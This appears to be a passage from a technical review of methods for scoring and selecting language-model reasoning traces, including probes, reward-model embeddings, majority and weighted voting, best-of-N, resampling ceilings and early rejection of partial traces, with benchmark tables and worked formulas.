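| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
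| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain over majority voting is four problems and the others are two, one or none. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Polaris-4B trace that CLUE ranked highest was right less often than a trace picked at random. Like the value model in Value-Guided Search, CLUE seems better at improving a vote than at picking a single trace.

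The result on AIME 2024 with the smallest policy is large enough to suggest that the activations contain information about the individual trace, but it is less clear what that information is. It may partly be length, since wrong traces tend to be longer and the baselines (votes, token confidence and GPT-4o) did not include a rule that simply selects shorter traces.

Liang and colleagues also found that CLUE worked poorly on two models trained by imitating correct solutions and better on models trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest the reason is that imitation never shows a model what failure looks like. This is plausible, but the comparison again rests on differences of about one AIME problem.

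### Three ways to use a reward model's embedding

The most direct way is to train a new classifier on the embeddings. Since the reward is already a weighted sum, training a linear classifier amounts to replacing the weights w, which were fitted to people's preferences, with weights fitted to other labels, such as those from an answer checker.

Another way is to reject traces that lie far from the data the reward model knows. Suppose embeddings had only two entries and the reward were h₁ + 2h₂. The training traces average (2, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first entry and 0.5 in the second, and the entries are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a new embedding is, taking this spread into account:

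d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average and Σ the covariance matrix. In this example, the formula reduces to √(((h₁ − 2)/2)² + ((h₂ − 1)/0.5)²).

| Trace | Embedding | Reward | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (5, 1) | 7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| B | (2, 2.5) | 7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Trace B is the more unusual one because training traces vary a lot in the first entry and very little in the second. Ordinary distance makes A look more unusual, and the reward can't separate the two. A threshold of 2.5 keeps A and rejects B. If the training embeddings follow a normal distribution, this threshold would also reject about 4% of traces from the same distribution.

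That threshold doesn't carry over to real embeddings. When embeddings have 4,096 entries, a typical training trace has a distance of about 64, and the covariance matrix has over eight million distinct entries to estimate. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for prompts, uses a version with two averages, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe ones, and flags an input that is far from both. Unlike CLUE, the same design with correct and wrong traces could decline to classify a trace.

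The remaining option is to estimate how uncertain the reward is. If least squares had fitted the weights to n training traces with noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of a predicted reward would be σ√((1 + d²)/n). With n = 25 and σ = 2, that is 0.72 for A and 1.26 for B. Subtracting two standard errors leaves A with 5.56 and B with 4.47, so A now ranks higher. This is an approximation, because reward models train on preferences with a different loss. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses last-layer embeddings for a similar reason. The embedding is general, but the weights on it depend on the preference data, so they become unreliable on inputs unlike that data.

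All these rules can fail on a long trace. Because distance measures familiarity, they can accept a wrong solution in the usual style and reject a correct one that uses an unusual method. If the embedding is an average over tokens, averaging can also hide a strange passage. *AP-OOD* (2026) demonstrates this weakness with normal and abnormal sequences that have the same mean.

Distance from the training data and reward-model uncertainty can also give opposite rankings of which policies look safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with different strengths of a penalty for departing from their starting model. Stronger penalties produced responses closer to the reward model's training data, but an ensemble of reward models was more uncertain about them.

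### What the tests show

Most tests of these rules use ordinary responses to general prompts. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), discarding responses above an uncertainty threshold made the remaining rewards more reliable. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. A filter needs this difference, but it doesn't show that the unfamiliar responses were worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied an uncertainty probe to reward models and examined 257 cases where the probe changed the preferred response. A language-model judge rated the new choices as expressing more uncertainty (3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale), but this difference in tone doesn't show whether they were more likely to be correct.

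There are few direct tests on reasoning traces. The most detailed is in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's hidden states on ordinary solutions to GSM8K training problems. The network's error should be small on familiar text and large on unfamiliar text, so the paper put the squared error and the reward on a common scale and subtracted the error from the reward. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was a general one trained on human preferences. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answer.

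| Test | Reward alone, at its best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Selecting traces by reward alone became less accurate as the number of samples grew, and adding the penalty prevented most of this decline. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward worked best. Accuracy also depended on the reward model's features. When the small network learned to reproduce a randomly initialized network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

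Part of the gain probably comes from better formatting, which a preference for familiar text can produce without evaluating the reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that lacked the required answer line first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th and raised a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is worse than guessing, since many of the questions offer only a few options. This suggests that many of the chosen responses had no answer the grader could read.

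### Cost, access and transfer

| Score | Extra computation per trace | Access needed | If the policy changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the policy | Almost none | The policy's activations | Retrain on new labelled traces |
| CLUE | Almost none | The policy's activations | Recompute both averages |
| Scalar reward | One pass of the reward model | The text and the reward model's output | Runs unchanged, but needs checking |
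| Rule on a reward model's embedding | The same pass and a small calculation | The text and the reward model's activations | Runs unchanged, but may reject the new style |

Probes are very small. The one that Davidov and colleagues use adds about 10,000 parameters, and *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a probe with fewer than 10 million as a substitute for PRMs that judge each step. Probes save compute compared with a large PRM that runs at every step. The saving matters less compared with a small value model like the one in Value-Guided Search, which already adds very little compute to generation. Yu, Wu and Block say that their penalty takes about as much compute as the reward.

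A developer who uses a commercial model through an interface usually can't see its activations. The developer can instead feed the text to an open model and read that model's activations, but this requires another pass. Liang and colleagues did this with traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using Nemotron-1.5B as the reader, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem out of 30.

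Probes transfer unevenly across tasks, and their ranking of answers transfers better than their calibration. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested probes for an 8-billion-parameter model on datasets they weren't trained on. The probe trained on MATH reached an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K, as good as the probe trained on GSM8K, and 0.76 on AIME. But its average calibration error rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME. About 77% of answers were correct in the MATH data and 35% in the AIME data, so the probe's scores on AIME were probably much too high. Its AUROC on logic puzzles was 0.63, and even a probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67.

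CLUE has been less convincing outside mathematics. Using new averages computed from general questions in physics, law, finance and other subjects, it correctly classified 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's traces. The test set appears to have had 1,263 traces of one class and 2,737 of the other, in which case assigning every trace to the larger class would score 68%.

### What a successful probe may be reading

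The early probe that Bulut rebuilt did no better than chance within a problem. Its pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and to about 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. Bulut suggests that the first hidden states still reflect the prompt, and with it the problem's difficulty. Bulut also predicts that a within-problem test would lower the AUROCs for intermediate answers, but this has not been tested.

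A signal that separates correct from incorrect traces of the same problem can still come from style or timing. Bulut found a strong within-problem signal in only three of 22 problems, and in two of those the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, a probe on the first 48 tokens picked the correct one in 71% of 237 pairs. A simple model based on word frequencies in the same tokens picked it in 76%. The conclusion came later in the correct answer than in the incorrect one in 78% of the pairs.

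A probe can predict that a trace will fail without locating the error. Subhnil and colleagues used roll-outs to find the step after which a trace had almost no chance of recovering. They then trained a probe to identify that step in traces from a 4-billion-parameter model, but in ten runs it never beat a rule that always picks a point a fixed fraction of the way through. Averaging several of these probes did beat the rule in one of two training setups, so the activations probably contain some information about the location. Subhnil and colleagues think much of this information is hidden by noise in the labels, which came from as few as four roll-outs per prefix. Even precise labels wouldn't show whether the reasoning is valid, because a roll-out counts as a success whenever its final answer is right.

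## Filtering complete answers

Once every finished trace has a score, the system needs a rule for choosing one answer. It can return the highest-scoring answer, accept answers that score above a threshold, or hold a vote that weights each trace by its score. Plain majority voting is an alternative that needs no learned score.

### Four rules on one problem

Best-of-N generates N traces, scores each one and returns the answer of the trace with the highest score.

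Threshold acceptance compares each trace's score with a fixed cutoff. A developer collecting training data keeps every trace that passes. A system that must give one answer can pick a passing trace at random, or it can generate traces one at a time and stop at the first that passes, which is known as rejection sampling. With the same maximum number of traces, the two methods are equally accurate, but stopping early generates fewer traces. If no trace passes, the system gives no answer.

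Weighted voting groups the traces by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total. Majority voting returns the answer with the most traces, regardless of their scores.

The rules can disagree. Suppose a policy writes eight traces for the milk problem, whose answer is $616. The scores are again invented.

| Answer | Mistake | Scores | Traces | Total score |
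| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $616 | none | 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 | 3 | 2.45 |
| $651 | 68 − 18 = 60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 4 | 1.15 |
| $700 | ignores the 24 gallons left | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns $651, best-of-N returns $700, and weighted voting returns $616. A threshold of 0.5 keeps four traces, three of them correct, so a random pick from those four is right 75% of the time.

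### When each rule suits

Best-of-N needs only a ranking, and it works for proofs and programs, where two correct traces rarely match word for word. However, one overrated trace can decide the result, and a larger N gives the policy more chances to write one. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, examined a mathematics question that a 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-N's accuracy on this question stayed below 80% even at large N, because the rewards of correct and wrong answers overlapped. On about 175 of 500 problems, best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time, so success depended heavily on which traces the policy happened to write.

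Threshold acceptance suits tasks where a wrong answer is worse than none, and it uses less of the budget on easy problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, simulated it on competitive programming problems and found that stopping at the first answer that passed used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success. It works poorly when there is only one attempt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues that a coding agent resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

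Voting needs answers that repeat, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It also needs the right answer to be common enough. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the right answer has probability p₁ and each wrong answer k has a lower probability p_k, majority voting over N traces fails with probability at most

Σ_k exp(−N(√p₁ − √p_k)²).

If each trace has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer and a 15% chance of reaching each of four wrong ones, a vote over 64 traces picks the right answer at least 91% of the time. But if the right answer has a 30% chance and one wrong answer has a 40% chance, a vote over 500 traces picks the right answer less than 3% of the time, and adding traces lowers that rate further.

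Weighting by score can correct that vote. With many traces, weighted voting returns the answer with the highest product of frequency and average score, so the right answer wins if its average score is more than 4/3 that of the wrong one. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can still fail in the worst case, even with exact rewards. Suppose 20% of traces give the right answer and score 1, while 50% give a partly right answer and score 0.5. The right answer's weighted share is 0.20 and the partly right answer's is 0.25, so the partly right answer wins even with a very large number of traces, whereas best-of-N almost always finds the right one. Best-of-N therefore makes most sense when the score is very reliable and the right answer is rare, and weighted voting when the score is mediocre and the right answer is fairly common.

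### Head-to-head results

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the rules in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer trained to rank correct solutions above wrong ones. They also tested a "pessimistic" rule, which averages the scores in each group of n matching answers and subtracts 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1), a penalty that is larger for smaller groups. In the milk example, this rule scores $616 at 0.56, $700 at 0.43 and $651 at 0.08.

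| Rule, with 32 traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trace, no selection | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Most of the improvement over a single trace comes from majority voting. Weighting the vote by score adds 0.5 to 2.2 points, and on the three mathematics tests best-of-N does worse than an unweighted vote. Montgomery and colleagues report narrow error margins, but these cover only the variation from resampling traces. On an AIME, a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem, and it could easily differ on another year's exam.

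Other papers report a similar ranking. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-N on AIME 2024 with eight or more traces, whether the policy wrote short or long traces. Weighted voting also beat best-of-N in Value-Guided Search. When Wang and colleagues weighted the votes with the two older PRMs instead, accuracy was 39.8% and 41.2%, no worse than the 39.7% from majority voting. A weak score lowers the accuracy of weighted voting little because, if scores are unrelated to correctness, each answer's total is roughly proportional to its number of traces, as in a majority vote.

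Voting can also improve best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues draw thousands of small random subsets from the N traces, select the highest-scoring answer in each subset, and return the answer selected most often. This takes almost no extra computation, and it beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, policy and reward model. The subsets have to be much smaller than N. If each contained N traces, about 63% of them would include the top-scoring trace and select its answer, so the method would reduce to best-of-N.

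Majority voting does worse against scorers that use more compute. *Heimdall* (2025) presents a model that reasons at length about each solution before judging it. With equal numbers of solutions, majority voting came last among the rules tested and levelled off at 70%. That comparison doesn't count the compute used for checking. Montgomery and colleagues calculate that checking 32 solutions once with Heimdall takes over 50% more compute than writing them, while their own smaller scorer adds 2%. On AIME 2025, votes that used the smaller scorer were more accurate than Heimdall up to a budget of roughly 35 traces, and Heimdall was more accurate at some larger budgets.

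The best rule also depends on the subject. Iyengar compared two ways of choosing among answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was best-of-N, using a score that combines several weak verifiers. The other picked at random among the answers that a language-model judge had accepted. Best-of-N reached 86–93% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, against about 81% for the judge. On GPQA, best-of-N reached about 43%, below the judge's 46–49%.

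Extra traces soon add little accuracy under any of these rules. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per MATH problem, accuracy with majority voting or a reward model rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied 185 sets of scored answers in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. In the median set, best-of-N came within about three points of its best accuracy by the tenth trace.

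### The same filter on easy and hard problems

In a hypothetical example, a filter screens 1,000 traces from problems of two difficulty levels, keeping 90% of the correct traces and 20% of the wrong ones.

| Base accuracy | Correct traces kept | Wrong traces kept | Share of all traces kept | Share of kept traces that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 360 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 48% | 75% |
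| 5% | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 23.5% | 19% |

The last column is the filter's selective accuracy. It falls from 75% to 19% although the filter's error rates haven't changed, because hard problems supply many more wrong traces to let through. The odds show this most clearly:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (share of correct traces kept / share of wrong traces kept).

Here the last factor is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. At 40% accuracy, the odds that a trace is correct rise from 2:3 to 3:1, or 75%. On hard problems with 5% accuracy, where filtering is most needed, the odds rise from 1:19 to only about 1:4.2, so about four in five traces that pass are wrong. To reach 75% on these problems while still keeping 90% of correct traces, the filter would have to accept only 1.6% of wrong ones instead of 20%.

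### The ceiling on resampling

Resampling until a trace passes the filter doesn't solve this problem. Extra attempts raise the chance that some trace will pass without making a passing trace more likely to be correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) was the first paper to explain this clearly.

To derive the limit, let p be the policy's accuracy on a problem, τ the share of correct traces that the filter accepts and f the share of wrong ones. Each attempt gives a correct trace that passes with probability a = τp, and any passing trace with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The first pass comes on attempt k and is correct with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a, since the k − 1 attempts before it must all fail. Adding this up over N attempts gives

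P(success) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of policies. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the selective accuracy. For the filter above on the 5% problems, ten attempts give a success rate of 17.8% and unlimited attempts give 19.1%. The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent and that the filter's error rates stay the same.

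Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They filtered programs with the original unit tests, then checked correctness with much larger test suites. Unit tests are not a learned score, but the argument applies to any filter that accepts some wrong answers. They generated at least 200 programs per task for most models on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

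Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if compute is free but a wrong program that passes the tests does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a fixed penalty, and finding no passing program scored 0. The best maximum number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with high enough penalties it was best not to try at all. Without a penalty, the expected score never falls as the number of attempts grows. The result also depends on the model. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false passes rose slowly, which allowed many more attempts at low penalties. They could not explain the slow rise.

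A program that passes the tests on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong, because repeated failure is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model writes a correct program in 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and in 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and a program that passes is correct 58% of the time on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

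### Later work on the ceiling

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed this pattern for mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed a practical verifier, and the share of wrong answers was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges doing the same check found fewer of the errors.

Results on stronger policies can look contradictory because "false positive rate" has two meanings. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use it for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that this rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. These findings can both be true because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though more of them pass as a share. If the tests accept every correct program, a model with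 10% accuracy whose wrong programs pass 1.5% of the time has a ceiling of 88%, while one with 87% accuracy whose wrong programs pass 31% of the time has a ceiling of 96%.

A learned score has a different ceiling at every threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out what happens as the threshold rises. The accuracy of threshold acceptance approaches

rp / (rp + 1 − p),

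where r is the ratio of τ to f at the strictest thresholds, or the slope of the score's ROC curve at its origin. At 5% accuracy, r = 4.5 gives the same 19% as before and r = 100 gives 84%. Best-of-N approaches the same limit, because with enough traces its winner always comes from the very top of the score range.

If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, threshold acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of traces. Dorner and colleagues saw this advantage on GSM8K and MATH-500, but it disappeared as the number of traces grew. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found that best-of-N beat every threshold tested when given two or more attempts. The two comparisons count traces differently. Iyengar gave both rules the same fixed number of attempts, while Dorner and colleagues counted only the traces that threshold acceptance generated before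 stopping.

Results with few traces are a poor guide to performance in the limit of many traces, because they depend on the scores of ordinary answers, while the limit depends only on the highest scores. In one test by Dorner and colleagues on GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at small budgets but differed at larger ones.

The limit disappears if a threshold exists that accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones. A formal proof checker meets this condition, but a learned score can't guarantee it. Adding other checks can bring a learned score closer. *T1* (2025) uses software tools to reject wrong solutions before scoring. It proves, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that rejecting wrong answers more reliably always raises best-of-N accuracy.

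Voting is another way to get past the ceiling, which applies to picking one passing trace, because a vote also uses agreement between traces. Suppose the filter that keeps 90% of correct traces and 20% of incorrect ones is applied to a problem with 5% accuracy, where the most common wrong answer appears in 20% of traces. The traces that pass with that wrong answer are 4% of the original set, and those that pass with the right answer are 4.5%. With enough traces, the right answer wins the vote, although a randomly chosen survivor is correct only 19% of the time. In general, the right answer wins with this filter if every wrong answer is less than 4.5 times as common as the right one before filtering.

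That calculation assumes the filter is equally likely to accept every wrong answer, but real scorers often accept the same plausible mistake repeatedly. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them had each been accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority vote of nine judge calls therefore left the average ceiling at about 72%, the same as with one call. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls raised the ceiling from 57% to 64%.

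### The benefits and costs of judging at the end

All of these rules are applied after the policy has finished, so the scorer can use the whole argument. A trace that corrects an early mistake gets credit for doing so. The final answer is available for voting or for checking with tools. The scorer can also skip the exploratory reasoning, as Montgomery and colleagues did when they removed it and scored only the written solution that follows. False rejections are easier to count than they are for unfinished traces.

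Filtering complete answers wastes compute because the policy writes every bad trace to the end. In the AIME 2025 test by Montgomery and colleagues, scoring 32 solutions took less compute than writing one more, but 48% of the traces were wrong, so roughly half of the generation compute went into traces that an ideal filter would discard. The waste is greater on hard problems. With the filter that keeps 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones, a policy with 40% accuracy writes 2.8 complete traces on average for each one that is both correct and accepted. At 5% accuracy, it writes 22. If every step carries its own risk of a fatal mistake, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the trace.

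## Rejecting partial traces during generation

A system can save some of the compute used on bad traces by scoring partial traces as the policy generates them and stopping the weakest ones.

### One loop, three choices

Most methods run the same loop. The policy extends each active trace by a block of tokens, a model scores the new prefixes, and the system stops the lowest-scoring ones while the policy continues the others. Best-of-N or a vote then picks an answer from the finished traces. Value-Guided Search runs this loop but also branches the surviving prefixes to replace the ones it drops.

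The designer has to decide when to score partial traces, how many to drop, and how to combine the scores each trace has received so far.

Scoring traces earlier saves more tokens, but the extra savings are modest. Suppose the policy generates 64 traces of 8,000 tokens each, and the system scores them once partway through and drops half. Scoring after 500 tokens saves 47% of the tokens, scoring after 2,000 saves 38%, and scoring after 4,000 saves 25%. Scoring at 500 tokens instead of 2,000 therefore saves nine more percentage points, but gives the scorer only a quarter as much text to judge.

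A system can drop a fixed fraction of the traces, drop them one at a time, or drop every trace that scores below a fixed threshold. Dropping a fixed fraction needs only a ranking, so it works even if the scores are badly calibrated, and it makes the amount of compute predictable. But it drops the same fraction even when all the traces are good. With a fixed threshold, the number of dropped traces varies with the problem, but the system can reject every trace on a hard problem. Under any of these rules, each additional check makes it more likely that a noisy score will cause a good trace to be rejected, and the threshold has to be set to control that risk.

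The way of combining scores can decide which trace goes. Here are three traces after three looks, with invented scores.

| Trace | Scores so far | Latest | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slipped, then recovered | 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Started well, then went wrong | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Steady | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A system that drops the lowest-ranked trace would drop the second if it ranks by latest score, the third if it ranks by mean score, and the first if it ranks by minimum score. The latest score is the natural choice when values are exact, but real scores are noisy. The mean smooths out some of that noise but reacts slowly to changes. The minimum can't rise after a low score, so it suits policies that can't repair their mistakes.

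### Speculative Rejection

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) introduced the loop in this form in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. They wanted to use a single GPU to match the results of best-of-N with thousands of responses. During generation, the GPU stores intermediate results for every token of every response in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache is almost empty at the start, but it limits how many responses can run in parallel at the end. Speculative Rejection fills the unused space with extra responses.

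One method starts with far more responses than the GPU could hold at full length. When memory is about to run out, a reward model scores every unfinished response together with its prompt. The system stops the lowest-scoring fraction α of these responses and lets the rest continue until memory is nearly full again. Responses that finish keep their final reward, and the system returns the finished response with the highest reward. With α = 0 and a starting batch of N, the method is ordinary best-of-N.

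Memory determines when the cuts happen, and therefore where in the traces they fall. For example, a GPU might have room for 960,000 tokens and be generating 3,840 traces that would each run to 8,000 tokens, with α = 0.5.

| Tokens per trace at the cut | Traces before the cut | Traces after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 3,840 | 1,920 |
| 500 | 1,920 | 960 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 480 |
| 2,000 | 480 | 240 |
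| 4,000 | 240 | 120 |

The policy writes 3.4 million tokens in total, 11% of the 30.7 million that best-of-3,840 would need. But half of the traces are rejected when only 3% of their text has been written, and three quarters have been rejected by 6%. Memory fills fastest early in generation, so the largest cuts happen when the score is based on the least text.

Sun and colleagues justify stopping some responses early by the correlation between partial and final rewards. For one prompt, they generated 1,000 responses and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored lower at that point than the eventual best one would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. A real system can't know in advance which response will end up best, so this figure is an upper limit for that prompt.

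The main test of Speculative Rejection used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. One GPU could generate 120 responses for best-of-N, and each doubling of N doubled the number of GPUs. With Llama-3-8B as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or 1,920 to 3,840 responses, to match in similar time. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, whose shorter responses allowed fewer rounds of rejection.

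Part of the advantage probably comes from the software. Best-of-N ran on the standard generation function of a popular library, while Speculative Rejection had its own inference system. A separate test, which used the text's probability as the score, showed an unexpectedly large speedup, and Sun and colleagues attribute some of it to an inefficiency in that library.

A high reward also does not guarantee a good response. GPT-4-Turbo preferred Speculative Rejection's responses to those from best-of-120 in 66.2% of cases on average, and best-of-3,840's in 62.9%. With Mistral-7B as the policy, however, best-of-3,840 did better, with 76.1% against 69.4%.

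These results are weak evidence about long reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help breaking into a bank account. One response opens by refusing and another by describing how hackers begin, so the opening words are enough to tell which is better. But a solution to a competition problem can start well and go wrong thousands of tokens later, or start badly and recover. Sun and colleagues note that reward models learn to judge complete responses, and they suggest using value models instead.

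### Early rejection with process reward models

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) rejects traces before they finish a reasoning step. In an ordinary search guided by a PRM, the policy writes one step for each of N traces, the PRM scores the finished steps, and the system keeps the best N/M traces and writes M continuations of each. In the paper's version, the PRM scores each trace after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step, and the policy completes the step only for the best N/M traces.

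The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter policies, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, and kept a quarter of the traces at each step. The paper reports that this cut computing by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 1.5 to 4 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without loss of accuracy. The detailed results are more mixed. This table shows accuracy with 16 traces and the larger PRM.

| Policy and test | Score finished steps | Cut at 32 tokens | Cut at 64 | Cut at 128 | Computing at 128 |
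| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, SAT-MATH | 39.6% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 39.1% | 4.0 times less |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 49.1% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 1.8 times less |
| Qwen, SAT-MATH | 46.3% | 45.6% | 48.5% | 50.9% | 6.5 times less |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 51.4% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 2.0 times less |

Rejecting traces after 32 tokens lowered accuracy in all four rows of that SAT-MATH test. The largest loss came with four traces, where Llama's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 30.8%. Across all listed settings, the savings ranged from 1.07 to 14 times, a wider range than the headline figures.

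Cutting traces later was more accurate with this PRM and, surprisingly, used less compute, even though each dropped trace was longer by then. Cheshmi and colleagues think that more accurate cuts leave fewer weak traces for the policy to extend at length. The gains for Qwen are harder to explain. If an early score only approximates the finished step's score, selecting on the early score should at best match selecting on the finished one. A six-point improvement suggests that the PRM's score for a finished step was a poor guide to which trace would succeed.

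### The error bound and the length of the prefix

Cheshmi and colleagues also offer a guarantee. Let N traces compete, let Δ be the smallest gap between the expected partial score of the best trace and that of any other, and let σ be the size of the noise. Then

P(best trace is dropped) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ² / 4σ²).

The paper describes this risk as falling exponentially with prefix length, but the formula does not include length. Length affects the bound only through the gap Δ and the noise σ, so a longer prefix lowers the bound only if the gap grows faster than the noise. The gap must also be large. With 16 traces, the bound stays above 100% until the gap is 3.3 times the noise, and it falls to 5% at 4.8 times. Among many traces, two of the best are likely to be nearly tied, which makes Δ close to zero and the bound useless.

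Their simplified model shows when waiting does help. Each token adds an independent random amount to a trace's score, and better traces have a higher average per token. If two traces differ by δ per token on average and the standard deviation is s, then after τ tokens the gap is δτ while the noise in the difference is only s√(2τ). The worse trace is ahead with probability

Φ(−δ√τ / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The middle column below uses δ = 0.1 and s = 1. The last column adds a small error that stays the same throughout a trace, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token. A PRM that misjudges a trace's whole approach would make this kind of error.

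| Tokens scored | Misranked, independent noise | Misranked, with a lasting error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 34% | 36% |
| 64 | 29% | 33% |
| 128 | 21% | 30% |
| 200 | 16% | 28% |
| 800 | 2% | 25% |

With independent noise, the misranking rate falls from 16% at 200 tokens to 2% at 800, and the exponential claim holds. With the lasting error, it never falls below 24%. Real scores are probably closer to the lasting-error case, since successive prefixes of one trace share most of their text. Another assumption in the model is that the better trace is better from its first token. If two traces are equally good until one makes a mistake at token 3,000, no score can separate them before then.

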